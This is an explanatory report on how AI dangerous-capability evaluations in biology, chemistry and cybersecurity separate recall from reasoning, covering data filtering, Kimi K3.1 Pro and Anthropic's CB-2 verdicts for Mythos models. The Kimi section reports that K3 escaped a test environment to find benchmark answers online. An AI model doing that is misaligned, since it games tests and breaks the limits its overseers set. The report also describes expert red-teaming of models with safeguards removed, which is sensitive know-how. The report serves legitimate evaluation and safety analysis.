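The team checked several possible causes, other than missing knowledge, for the drop in score after filtering. To see whether filtering had made the models worse in general, they compared the weak-filter model with the unfiltered one. It scored 44.7% on MMLU, against 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and the two were about equal on a test of everyday physical common sense. The filter had also removed some multiple-choice questions, so the filtered models might have had less practice with them. To test this, the team gave the unfiltered and weak-filter models about 99,000 more multiple-choice documents. Both gained roughly two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

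A model may also hold knowledge that it does not show. Developers can train a finished model to suppress a subject, but the knowledge often remains in the weights, and a little further training brings it back. In this experiment, further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, unrelated to biological threats, restored the knowledge in models trained to suppress it but not in the filtered models. Even after training on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered topics, the filtered models remained well below the unfiltered model, which is strong evidence that the knowledge was absent and not just hidden.

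The filtered models could still use such knowledge when someone supplied it. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. The test required little reasoning, because the team had designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the summary. But it shows that filtering affects the knowledge stored in a model's weights and not its reading comprehension, so a filtered model with a search tool could recover much of what it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which would limit the uplift.

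For these models, a score on WMDP-Bio mostly reflects recall and skill with multiple-choice questions. The models were small, and even the unfiltered one got barely half of the questions right. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology, but the experiment cannot show how many.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has made a similar comparison with a far more capable model and a practical task. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

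As that post-training grew, the model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it released but kept the general programming tasks.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills and 33.3% for K3.

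The released version kept 48 of the 57 points that the uncut version gained over K3, or about five-sixths. That fraction can understate the importance of the removed material, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to differ. The released version failed 19% of tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5%.

One explanation for the remaining 81% is general skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess how the program will behave, run it and revise the guess, which is also how programmers find ordinary bugs. K3's results support this explanation. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so the two presumably share most of what they learned about security in pretraining. Yet K3 solved only a third of the tasks, and the training that made the difference was mostly general.

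But related material probably remained in the model too. Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages of training, so they could not erase what K3 had already learned. General programming data also includes repairs of security flaws and discussions of why programs crash, and a filter will miss some of these. Maier notes that Moonshot published no information about the training data, so outsiders cannot estimate how much of this material remained. K3 might also have raised its scores by looking up answers during the test. Constantin recalls that in August it escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

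The most likely explanation is a combination of general skill and leftover knowledge. K3 may have retained a good deal of knowledge about software flaws but been unable to complete long tasks, and better general training may then have let its successor use that knowledge. Moonshot's comparison cannot confirm this because it includes only one filtered version. O'Brien and colleagues tried two levels of filtering strictness and got nearly the same scores on the robust questions, which suggests that text the filter missed in the final phase of training was not the reason those scores stayed above chance.

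Filtering seems to remove facts more effectively than skills. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works on precise knowledge found in only a small part of the training data. Many documents teach programming, so removing the few about attacks leaves most of the skill in place. The same may be true of laboratory troubleshooting, which a model could learn from descriptions of harmless experiments, though neither study tested this.

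### Estimating the effect of each document

Training a new model to test the effect of each document would be impossibly expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They approximate how much more probable a particular answer would have become if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. For an answer *a* and a document *d*, the estimate is

influence = ∇log *p*(*a*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇log *p*(*d*)

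The term ∇log *p*(*a*) describes how to adjust each weight to make the answer more probable, and ∇log *p*(*d*) does the same for the document. The influence is large if learning the document moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable. The matrix *H* corrects for how much each change would worsen the model's fit to the rest of the training data.

If a model recalls which weekday comes 100 days after a Tuesday, the training documents that most influenced its answer should include some that state the answer. If it works the answer out, they should include some that show other numbers of days being divided by seven. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to make this kind of comparison and found that a model's reasoning draws more on documents that show a procedure than on documents that state the answer.

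That finding fits the general-skill explanation of Kimi's results, because a procedure that appears in many harmless documents survives the removal of the harmful ones. It also means that searching the training data for answers can miss what a model's success depends on. But a document that shows a procedure may be a worked example of almost the same problem, and then the model is adapting a solution it learned in training. Influence functions are also approximations, and Ruis and colleagues published their work in 2024, on models much weaker than today's.

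### Tracing memorization word by word

A model may reason through most of a problem and fall back on a familiar phrase at one step. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, try to find such steps. They take a token the model has written and list the 20 tokens it considered most probable at that point. They then check whether the more probable candidates are also the ones that more often follow the preceding words in the training data. The score for this local memorization is a rank correlation:

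local score = *ρ*(*P*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*w x*ᵢ)), for *i* = 1 to 20

Here *P*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability of candidate *x*ᵢ, and *f*(*w x*ᵢ) is how often the training data contains the preceding words *w* followed by that candidate. Two further scores use the same idea but count how often each candidate appears together with important words in the question, or with important words earlier in the model's answer.

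In one example, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5". The local score for the 5 was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the earlier answer and 0.03 for the question. The model seems to have continued a common phrase instead of counting.

Li and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2, a now outdated open model from November 2024, on arithmetic, counting and capitalising book titles. Local memorization was the strongest influence on up to 67% of the wrong tokens. Memorization scores were higher on more complex tasks and on unusual versions of a task. Memorization often supported correct answers on ordinary versions, but more often contributed to mistakes on unusual ones.

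These scores show a correlation with word frequency, which is weaker evidence than the word "memorization" implies. Common continuations are often correct, and a model that has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4 will also write a very frequent sequence of tokens. The method detects something closer to the learned association that Nwadike and colleagues call comprehension than to exact recall. It is more useful for explaining mistakes where the model followed a common but incorrect phrase.

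### A direction for reasoning

Other researchers examine the model's activations instead of its training data. Activations are lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer of the model. A list of 1,024 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. If reasoning and recall produce activations in different regions of that space, an assessor might be able to tell them apart by checking where the activations fall.

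In 2025 Hong and colleagues reported that a single direction in this space separates questions that call for reasoning from questions that call for memorized facts. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested that claim and asked whether the direction survives further training. The simplest way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another:

*d* = (mean activations on reasoning questions) − (mean activations on recall questions)

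Suppose there are only two dimensions, and that reasoning questions average (4, 1) and recall questions average (0, 3). The direction from the recall average to the reasoning average is (4, −2), and the midpoint between them is (2, 2). A new question at (3, 1) differs from the midpoint by (1, −1). Multiplying this difference by the direction, number by number, and adding the results gives 4 + 2 = 6. Because the result is positive, the question falls on the reasoning side.

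Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with 200 mathematics problems as reasoning questions and 200 trivia questions as recall questions. At the best layer, 99.75% of the questions could be classified correctly using a single direction in the model's activations, which matched the accuracy of a classifier that used all 1,024 dimensions.

However, a simple classifier using only the words of each question sorted 96% correctly. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, and the direction may largely reflect that difference in vocabulary. In an earlier version of the experiment, a classifier using only the length of each question sorted about 96.5% correctly. Nabi then matched the two groups for length, which reduced that figure to 65%, but did not match them for vocabulary.

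Another difficulty is that the labels describe the questions, not how the model answered them. The mathematics problems came from GSM8K and MATH, and if Qwen3 recalled the answer to one, the experiment would still count it as reasoning. Nabi recognizes the reverse problem, and writes of "factual recall" instead of memorization because a model may reason its way to a fact. So the direction shows that the model represents two types of question differently. An assessor who wants to know whether a model recalled a particular answer needs examples of both recall and reasoning on the same type of question.

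Nabi's second experiment compared the model with a version that someone else had trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics. A single direction still separated the groups perfectly, but it differed from the original one. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, averaged 0.453, or an angle of about 63 degrees. Two random directions in so many dimensions would have a cosine close to 0, so the new direction was still partly aligned with the old one. An assessor could not assume that a direction found in one model would work in the next version, and would have to find and check it again after each round of training.

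### Recall and reasoning in the same machinery

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, give evidence that recall and reasoning overlap inside the model, although the search for such a signal assumes they are separate processes. They trained very small models to add four-digit numbers and made 5% of the training answers wrong. For example, a model might see 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the sum is 5485. No method of addition gives 7143, so a model that reproduces it must have memorized it.

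The models first learned to add. By step 4,000 of training, they gave the correct sum for nearly all the corrupted problems, although they had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 they began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end of training they reproduced them almost perfectly.

The models still did the addition on corrupted problems whose wrong answers they had memorized. The team read the models' activations at each layer to see which first digit they indicated. At the third of the four layers, they indicated the first digit of the correct sum about 50% of the time and that of the memorized answer about 10% of the time. By the last layer, the memorized answer had almost completely replaced the correct one.

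In a second task, models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" They had to find the mentor first, unless they had memorized the final answer. Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the models' activations. This disrupted the answers that the models had to work out, but it also disrupted memorized ones, which did not require identifying the mentor. The models' memorized answers depended on the steps they used for reasoning.

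Larger language models may work differently, and they seldom have to memorize answers that contradict a rule they know. But if the overlap carries over to them, finding signs of reasoning inside a model does not prove that the reasoning produced its answer. Du and colleagues could tell reasoning from recall because the memorized answers were wrong. On a leaked benchmark, the memorized answers are usually right, so reasoning and recall would lead to the same answer.

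### What written reasoning can show

A model's written steps are much easier to read than its activations, but the steps can rationalize an answer that the model recalled. A model that remembers "Thursday" as the answer to the weekday question can still write that 14 weeks make 98 days and leave two to count. Every step is valid, and a reader can't tell from the text whether the model calculated the answer or already had it.

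Comparing a model's answers with and without written steps gives better evidence of whether the steps help it reach the answer. Li and colleagues found that OLMo 2 solved 89.8% of ordinary arithmetic formulas when it wrote out its steps and only 33.3% when it answered directly, so for most of these formulas the steps cannot have been a justification of an answer the model already had. When capitalising book titles, it got 87.5% right directly but only 26.7% with steps, probably because it had memorised how well-known titles look and spelling out the procedure gave it chances to make mistakes. On the unusual task of capitalising the last word of each title, writing out steps raised accuracy slightly, from 47.8% to 53.1%.

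Written reasoning steps that improve a model's accuracy are some evidence of reasoning. If they make no difference, the model may have recalled the answer or reasoned without writing the steps down. Models increasingly solve hard problems without written reasoning, so an answer given without steps is becoming even weaker evidence of recall.

### Access to weights and training data

Most of these methods require things that developers of closed models do not share.

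| Method | What an assessor needs |
|---|---|
| Training without certain material | The training data, and the means to train the model again |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data |
| Word-by-word tracing | The weights and a searchable index of the training data |
| Internal directions | The weights |
| Written reasoning | The full text of the reasoning |

Some methods need the training data as well as open weights. In 2025, Li and colleagues knew of only two model families with fully open and searchable training data, OLMo and Pythia, and Pythia was too poor at mathematics to be worth testing. An assessor can therefore use the tracing method only on models that are unlikely to be dangerous.

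Filtering experiments are also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models under a computing contract worth $476,000, and K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as each of those models. O'Brien's team published both filtered and unfiltered versions, so other researchers can repeat their tests. Moonshot released only the filtered K3.1 Pro, so outsiders can measure how well it exploits software flaws but not how much the removed material would have added to that ability.

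To make the comparison, a developer that filters its data has to train a second version of the model, though it could repeat only the later stages of training, as Moonshot did. Maier suggests asking other developers to report the same comparison. To interpret the result, an assessor would also need to know what the filter removed and how much related material it missed.

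## What biological and chemical evaluations measure

Public evaluations of biological and chemical risk differ in how much recall could contribute to a good score. Some test knowledge of published facts, which a model may have learned in training. Others use laboratory protocols or measurements that nobody has put online. In the most open-ended, experts work with a model and judge whether it contributed anything they lacked. WMDP, the multiple-choice test in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments, is among the easiest to pass by recall, since small models did much worse on it when they had not trained on the relevant texts.

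### Know-how that is hard to look up

The Virology Capabilities Test comes from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of new biotechnology. It is meant to test practical know-how that is hard to find by searching. Anthropic counts a score as notable if it matches or exceeds the experts' average, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice that average.

The answer to a test question can be hard to look up and still be in a model's training data. For example, a remark about an unreliable reagent may appear only once, in the methods section of a paper on another subject. Someone troubleshooting a failed experiment would not know to open that paper, but a model may have trained on it. Using questions that are hard to search for therefore does not rule out recall.

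Small differences between models on this test mean little. Anthropic recently changed how it runs the test so that newer models could use their thinking settings, and the same two models switched order. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 under the new one.

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that are not available online, which makes it harder to pass by recall. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. The models tested, all now outdated, did very well on written questions about biology and on a test of tacit knowledge, but fell far short of human experts at debugging protocols. Even a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with extra training in biology did not reach the experts' level.

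That pattern would make sense if the models had relied on recall for the other tests. But finding a mistake in a procedure is a different task from answering a question, and may be harder even when the procedure is public. Wallace and colleagues also had models answer the same questions several times and took the most common answer, but this did not raise scores on tests of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Voting would tend to cancel out random slips, so the models were probably missing something the questions required or making the same mistakes consistently.

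OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and was trained on the full amount. O'Brien and colleagues found a large effect when they removed nearly all the relevant documents. Halving the data may have had little effect because it left at least one copy of most facts, although gpt-oss and o4-mini were trained separately and also differ in other ways.

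An unpublished protocol usually describes a published technique. One laboratory's version may differ from the textbook version in a few temperatures and timings, so a model can recall the textbook version and look for the differences that matter. Success on TroubleshootingBench is therefore good evidence that a model can handle new instances of known problems. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life sciences research, still lists the test among the biological evaluations.

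Anthropic also runs two long virology tasks in which the model works as an agent on problems relating to known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Recall could explain much of that success, but the scores would still be relevant, because CB-1 concerns help with known weapons whether the model recalls the answers or works them out. OpenAI similarly defines "High" biological capability by the help a model gives novices with known threats, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate evaluations for that level and for a higher one, "Critical".

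### ABC-Bench

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing the work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the work itself by giving eight models programming tools and three tasks. One task was to design short DNA fragments that a supplier could make and that a standard method could join into a longer sequence. Another was to write a program that makes a liquid-handling robot carry out that method. Both draw on well-documented procedures, whereas the third task was a hazardous design problem with no published protocol.

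For comparison with the models, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of hands-on molecular biology and at least two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and spent 175 hours in total. The human average for each task is based on nine to 13 biologists. Each model attempted each task ten times. A program scored the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

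| | DNA fragments | Robot program | Unpublished design task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | 0.93 | refused over 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | 1.00 | refused all |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | 0.90 | refused all |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 | refused all |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
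| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

*The model refused at least half of the attempts, which the average leaves out.

Every model score in the table is above the experts' average. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can apply established methods as well as human experts, but are weaker at "making conceptual leaps". Accepting that conclusion requires first ruling out three other explanations for the lower scores on the unpublished task.

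Refusals did not lower the scores directly because the team excluded them, but they removed half of the models from the comparison, including some of the strongest. The other four models averaged 0.85 on the DNA fragments, 0.70 on the robot program and 0.55 on the unpublished task, so the drop remains when the same models are compared. Qwen3.5 is an exception, scoring 0.57 on both the robot program and the unpublished task. These results do not show how well GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 would have done.

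A refusal is also poor evidence of inability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. An early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests in a hazardous design benchmark. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. For the tests most prone to refusals, Anthropic avoids most of the problem by using an earlier version of its model without the usual training to refuse.

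Difficulty is harder to rule out. The experts scored about the same on the unpublished task (0.22) as on the robot program (0.20), which suggests both were equally hard for them. But the standard errors were 0.07 and 0.09, and the experts made programming errors as well as biological ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist would normally design DNA fragments with dedicated software or by hand, not by writing a program. The human scores therefore partly measure skill in Python and are a weak guide to how hard the biology was.

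Marking could also explain some of the difference. When nobody has published a solution, a program has to mark a design against general criteria. Anthropic plans to retire a related design test from SecureBio because its automatic marking may reject approaches that would work and accept ones that would not. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of that test's ten targets, and Anthropic is not confident that such results reflect what would happen in reality.

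The lack of a published protocol could plausibly explain the lower scores, but one task is not enough to establish that. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also scored 0.78 on that task, at the top of the experts' range. A model that could only recite protocols would be unlikely to score that high.

Liu and colleagues showed that good scores can carry over to a real laboratory. They gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, a manufacturer's instructions for joining DNA and photographs of a robot's equipment. A person passed on any error messages but did not correct the model's programs for the robot. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. The model did better than in the simulated version, probably because it kept seeing its errors until the program ran. Because the model had the instructions, the experiments tested whether it could apply a known procedure and required little recall.

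SecureBio found a similar difference between knowledge and practical work when it tested an unreleased model in April 2026. It reported that the model scored higher than all the human experts on tests of knowledge, while its results on ABC-Bench and a protein-design task were strong but less conclusive.

### Unpublished sequences

Anthropic's automated tests for novel weapons use data that the model cannot have been trained on. Anthropic runs two of these tests with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Both are harmless in themselves, but Anthropic treats them as early indicators of skills needed to develop a novel weapon. It considers good results necessary but not sufficient for developing one.

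In one of the Dyno tasks, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a laboratory measurement, but is not told what was measured. It has to predict the values for further sequences and then design new ones with values as high as possible. The prediction score is the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. The design score is the true value of the best sequence the model proposes.

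Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 leading candidates in the US job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model made eight attempts, with two hours of computing time, a graphics processor and a million tokens.

Anthropic set a lower threshold, which a model passes if its average score beats 75% of the human participants, and a higher one, which it passes if its average beats the best participant. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold for both design and prediction. On prediction it also beat the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant. Anthropic concludes that it "matches the top US labor-market performers". That is fair if "top" means roughly the best tenth, but one attempt out of eight doesn't show that the model usually performs as well as the best participant.

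Anthropic also gave models eight scored reports from earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, along with a larger budget of 24 hours and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, whereas earlier models had gained little or nothing on overall prediction. This suggests that Mythos 5.1 can learn from previous attempts, which is important in real research, but the larger budget may also have contributed to the improvement.

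In the other Dyno task, the model knows it is working on adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. The model receives 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's protein shell and estimates the probability that each will assemble properly. It submits its predictions once, without feedback. Dyno scores them by AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

Each model does the task under three kinds of condition:

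- It has only its own knowledge and general software.
- It also has ESM-2, an existing AI model of proteins.
- It has a public collection of protein sequences and must train its own protein model. This condition has three versions, with sequences related to the virus, a general collection, or both.

In every condition the model has 24 hours, one graphics processor, two million tokens and no internet access. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model, using only its own knowledge, beats a simple application of ESM-2. Mythos 5.1 did, with the highest score of any model tested in that condition. It also led with the general collection of proteins, but Claude Opus 5 did slightly better in the two conditions that included sequences related to the virus.

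Those related sequences come from a different type of the virus, so patterns in them can mislead. Anthropic read the models' work and found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both handled the mismatch sensibly, using different methods. A model that only applied the patterns it was given would have done worse.

A model is very unlikely to have recalled the answers to the Dyno tasks, because neither the sequences nor the objectives are public. But it can still recall useful methods and facts. For the RNA task, it can remember how to fit a statistical model to sequence data and choose promising candidates. For the virus task, it can use what it knows about how protein shells assemble. Anthropic calls the condition with no aids "reasoning only", but it tests knowledge stored in the model's weights as well as reasoning. The virus task has no human baseline, so a model's score can't be compared with a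 specialist's.

OpenAI now uses similar material. Its addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 also lists a test in which the model predicts whether these viral shells will assemble. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, Bio-Probe, based on 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and have not shared publicly. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. The model is very unlikely to be recalling the results, but the sample is small. If each result gave one yes-or-no question with even odds, a model that guessed would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9% of the time.

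### What experts found when they used the model

Anthropic also has specialists in biology and chemistry try to get dangerous help from its models. In this red teaming, they develop harmful scenarios with the model, then rate the uplift it gave them on the scale from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the result from 0 to 3. They mostly used an early version of Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards but with web search and research tools. A model can use search to find published ideas it did not learn in training, so a useful suggestion could have come from either search or training.

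The biologists gave the model a median uplift score of 2, meaning that it would save an expert a meaningful amount of time. Two of the three chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, the lowest possible score. None of the experts gave it a 4, the score for rare insights, but they rated the scenarios they produced with it as largely feasible.

All of Anthropic's automated tests in this area concern biology, so the public evidence about chemical weapons depends heavily on three chemists, who disagreed about whether the model was useful at all.

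The experts praised the model as a research partner for finding and summarising literature. But it tended to propose optimistic plans at first and understate practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to question its advice caught more of these errors. Anthropic also found that the model almost never invents citations any more, but sometimes misrepresents what a real paper concluded. So its wide recall of the literature is not fully reliable either, and a user may need expertise to notice the mistakes.

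Anthropic's science fellows, who took part for the first time, attempted a design task with instructions similar to the experts'. The model contributed substantially to their work, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible. The fellows said the model challenged weak ideas, but Anthropic lists among the model's weaknesses that it extends whatever framing a user supplies without challenging it. Both may be true of different conversations, but the contrast shows how much these findings depend on who uses the model and how.

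Frontier Design Group and Anthropic ran a tabletop exercise that tested more directly whether the model could make up for missing expertise. They paired each of five biologists with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The pairs had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded the plans.

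The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The strongest generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agrees. Specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected processes.

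These comparisons are weak because there were only five teams. If specialist training made no difference, one of the three generalist teams would have the highest innovation score 60% of the time. Every team also used the model, so the exercise did not measure how large the gap would have been without it. An ordinary specialist in plant disease may also be much easier to replace than the rare experts that CB-2 concerns.

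### New instances and new approaches

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 seem to conflict. The model designs RNA sequences about as well as some of the best people in the job market, but in red teaming and a tabletop exercise, it rarely produced anything that expert reviewers considered novel. It reliably recombined and extended published knowledge, and it tended to converge on the same design however people prompted it.

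The results are compatible because the two kinds of test measure different abilities. In the RNA task, someone else has chosen the problem, gathered the data and decided what counts as success. The model can apply familiar statistical methods and still produce a sequence nobody has seen before. In the open-ended exercises, the model has to find an approach worth trying, and reviewers compare that approach with what they already know. A model may therefore do well on the RNA task without being able to come up with a new approach.

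The open-ended exercises also differ from the RNA task in other ways, some of which may explain part of the contrast. The tabletop exercise lasted 16 hours, compared with two for the standard RNA task. The exercises require plans with many connected steps, whereas in the RNA task a model can check its predictions against some of the measurements it already has. A model that makes small errors might do well over two hours but badly over a whole project. The exercises also rely on people to judge novelty, whereas a laboratory measurement determines the value of an RNA sequence. A reviewer may call an idea new only because they have not read the paper it came from, or dismiss a sound idea because it resembles something familiar.

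A test could measure both accuracy and novelty on the same problem. Turner describes one from OpenAI, EUREKA-Bench, in which models develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy on held-out results and grades its novelty separately. A standard method adapted well would score high on accuracy and low on novelty, and a strange but useless method would do the reverse. The test's value depends on how well the graders know the field, because they might mistake an obscure published method that the model recalled for an original one.

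### How Anthropic reached its CB-2 verdicts

Anthropic's argument about CB-2 uses results from the Dyno tasks and from exercises with people. Failure on the Dyno tasks would have suggested that a model lacked skills needed for novel weapons. Mythos 5.1 succeeded, so those tasks could not rule out the capability, and the verdict depended mainly on the exercises with people. To replace a rare specialist, the model would need original ideas, sound strategic judgement, an accurate grasp of the literature and realistic technical estimates. Anthropic found it lacking in all four and concluded that it did not cross the threshold.

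This argument is reasonable, since a model that solves well-defined problems but needs an expert to choose and check them has not replaced the expert. Its weak point is the evidence for the model's shortcomings. The red teamers used a version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects these shortcomings were somewhat more pronounced in that version. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but says the difference between the versions modestly reduces its confidence. Better prompting and supporting software reduced some failures, though gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort.

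The verdicts had already become harder to reach by June, when Anthropic said its judgement on Mythos 5 was "much less clear" than for earlier models, according to the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026).

An outside review in September 2026 agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticised the evidence. The reviewers thought fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the decisive exercises. They estimated that the people who did the RNA task had resources worth two to ten times the model's, and suspected that a larger computing budget would have raised the model's scores. They also objected that Anthropic had not reported any independent assessment of its conclusions about biological and chemical risk.

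The small number of experts is the most serious of these problems, because the verdict depends on their judgement. A larger computing budget might well raise the model's score on the RNA task, but the score would still measure success on a well-defined problem. Extra computing would matter more if it also led to better ideas in the open-ended exercises. Dyno and Frontier Design Group helped run and grade parts of the evaluation, but that is different from reviewing the conclusion the company drew from it.

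SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that some outside testing is possible before a release. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and completed its report on November 13, four days before OpenAI released the model. It tested a version without biological safeguards as well as versions close to the public one. It found mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capability.

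### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the problem of a sudden change

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz quotes results from a larger exercise with two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of the 16 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

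Those estimates suggest a large time saving, but nobody measured how long the work would really take. The plans were less impressive, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best report overall came from a team of specialists in bacterial viruses. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered and how new an idea was. Some of the teams' practical difficulties may have come from the software around the model, so the scores could understate what it would do with better tools.

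Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, and thinks such a small improvement is unlikely to have taken it over the threshold. But he doubts that this method would catch a step change in advance. Someone might find a way around the models' usual failures, and a series of modest improvements in test scores would not necessarily give warning of it. He also complains that Anthropic has not made clear what results would have met the threshold.

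His complaint is fair. Anthropic publishes pass marks for its automated tests, but recent models have passed many of them without triggering CB-2. For the exercises with people, which it now relies on most, it has published rating scales but no score that would determine whether a model has crossed the CB-2 threshold. An average uplift of 3 might count as crossing it or as another sign of gradual progress. Without a rule set beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether the standard has stayed the same from one model to the next.

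His worry about a sudden change is also plausible, because supporting software can improve a model's results without any change to its weights. Yu and colleagues improved models' results on invented laws of physics this way, with software that helped the models keep track of hypotheses and evidence. If similar software could correct weak judgement in biology, a model that Anthropic had already tested and released could become much more useful. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous capability is harder to observe and measure in biology than in cybersecurity, where experts had better-defined thresholds to watch for.

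The essay *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* recommends adding warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which bottlenecks a model reduces, so that companies rely less on any one threshold. It points out that Anthropic already adds safeguards before a model crosses CB-2. A model that let generalists match specialists at planning, for example, might reach an intermediate level even if it had few original ideas. These levels would give companies a clearer rule for acting early if models improve gradually, but a sudden improvement could take a model past several at once.

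## What cybersecurity evaluations measure

An attack on software either works or fails, so a program can grade many cybersecurity tests without the expert judges that open-ended biology exercises need. The main types of test differ in how much of the answer a model could have seen in training. Some use old puzzles whose solutions are online. Others require the model to reproduce a known flaw that has already been fixed, or to search current software for unreported flaws.

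### Puzzles with published solutions

In a capture-the-flag competition, or CTF, the organisers hide a string of text, called the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program, file or website. Contestants prove they have solved the puzzle by submitting the flag. Many later publish write-ups that explain the solution, and some include the flag itself. A model trained on a write-up might reproduce the flag without any hacking. It might also recall the steps, but using them still takes some skill, because the model has to carry them out with real tools and recover from errors.

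Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. Anthropic used it as a general measure of its models' hacking ability until Claude Mythos Preview solved every puzzle it was given in all ten attempts. The company ran only 35 of the 40 puzzles because of limits in its own infrastructure. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about leading models, and did not include it in the five cyber tests it reported for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

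The model's 350 successes in 350 attempts are good evidence of reliability. If it failed one attempt in 50 on average, and the attempts were independent, it would have less than a 0.1% chance of such a record. Someone who wanted help with a similar, well-documented weakness could expect to get it. But the score doesn't show how much the model relied on write-ups, or how it would do on a puzzle without one.

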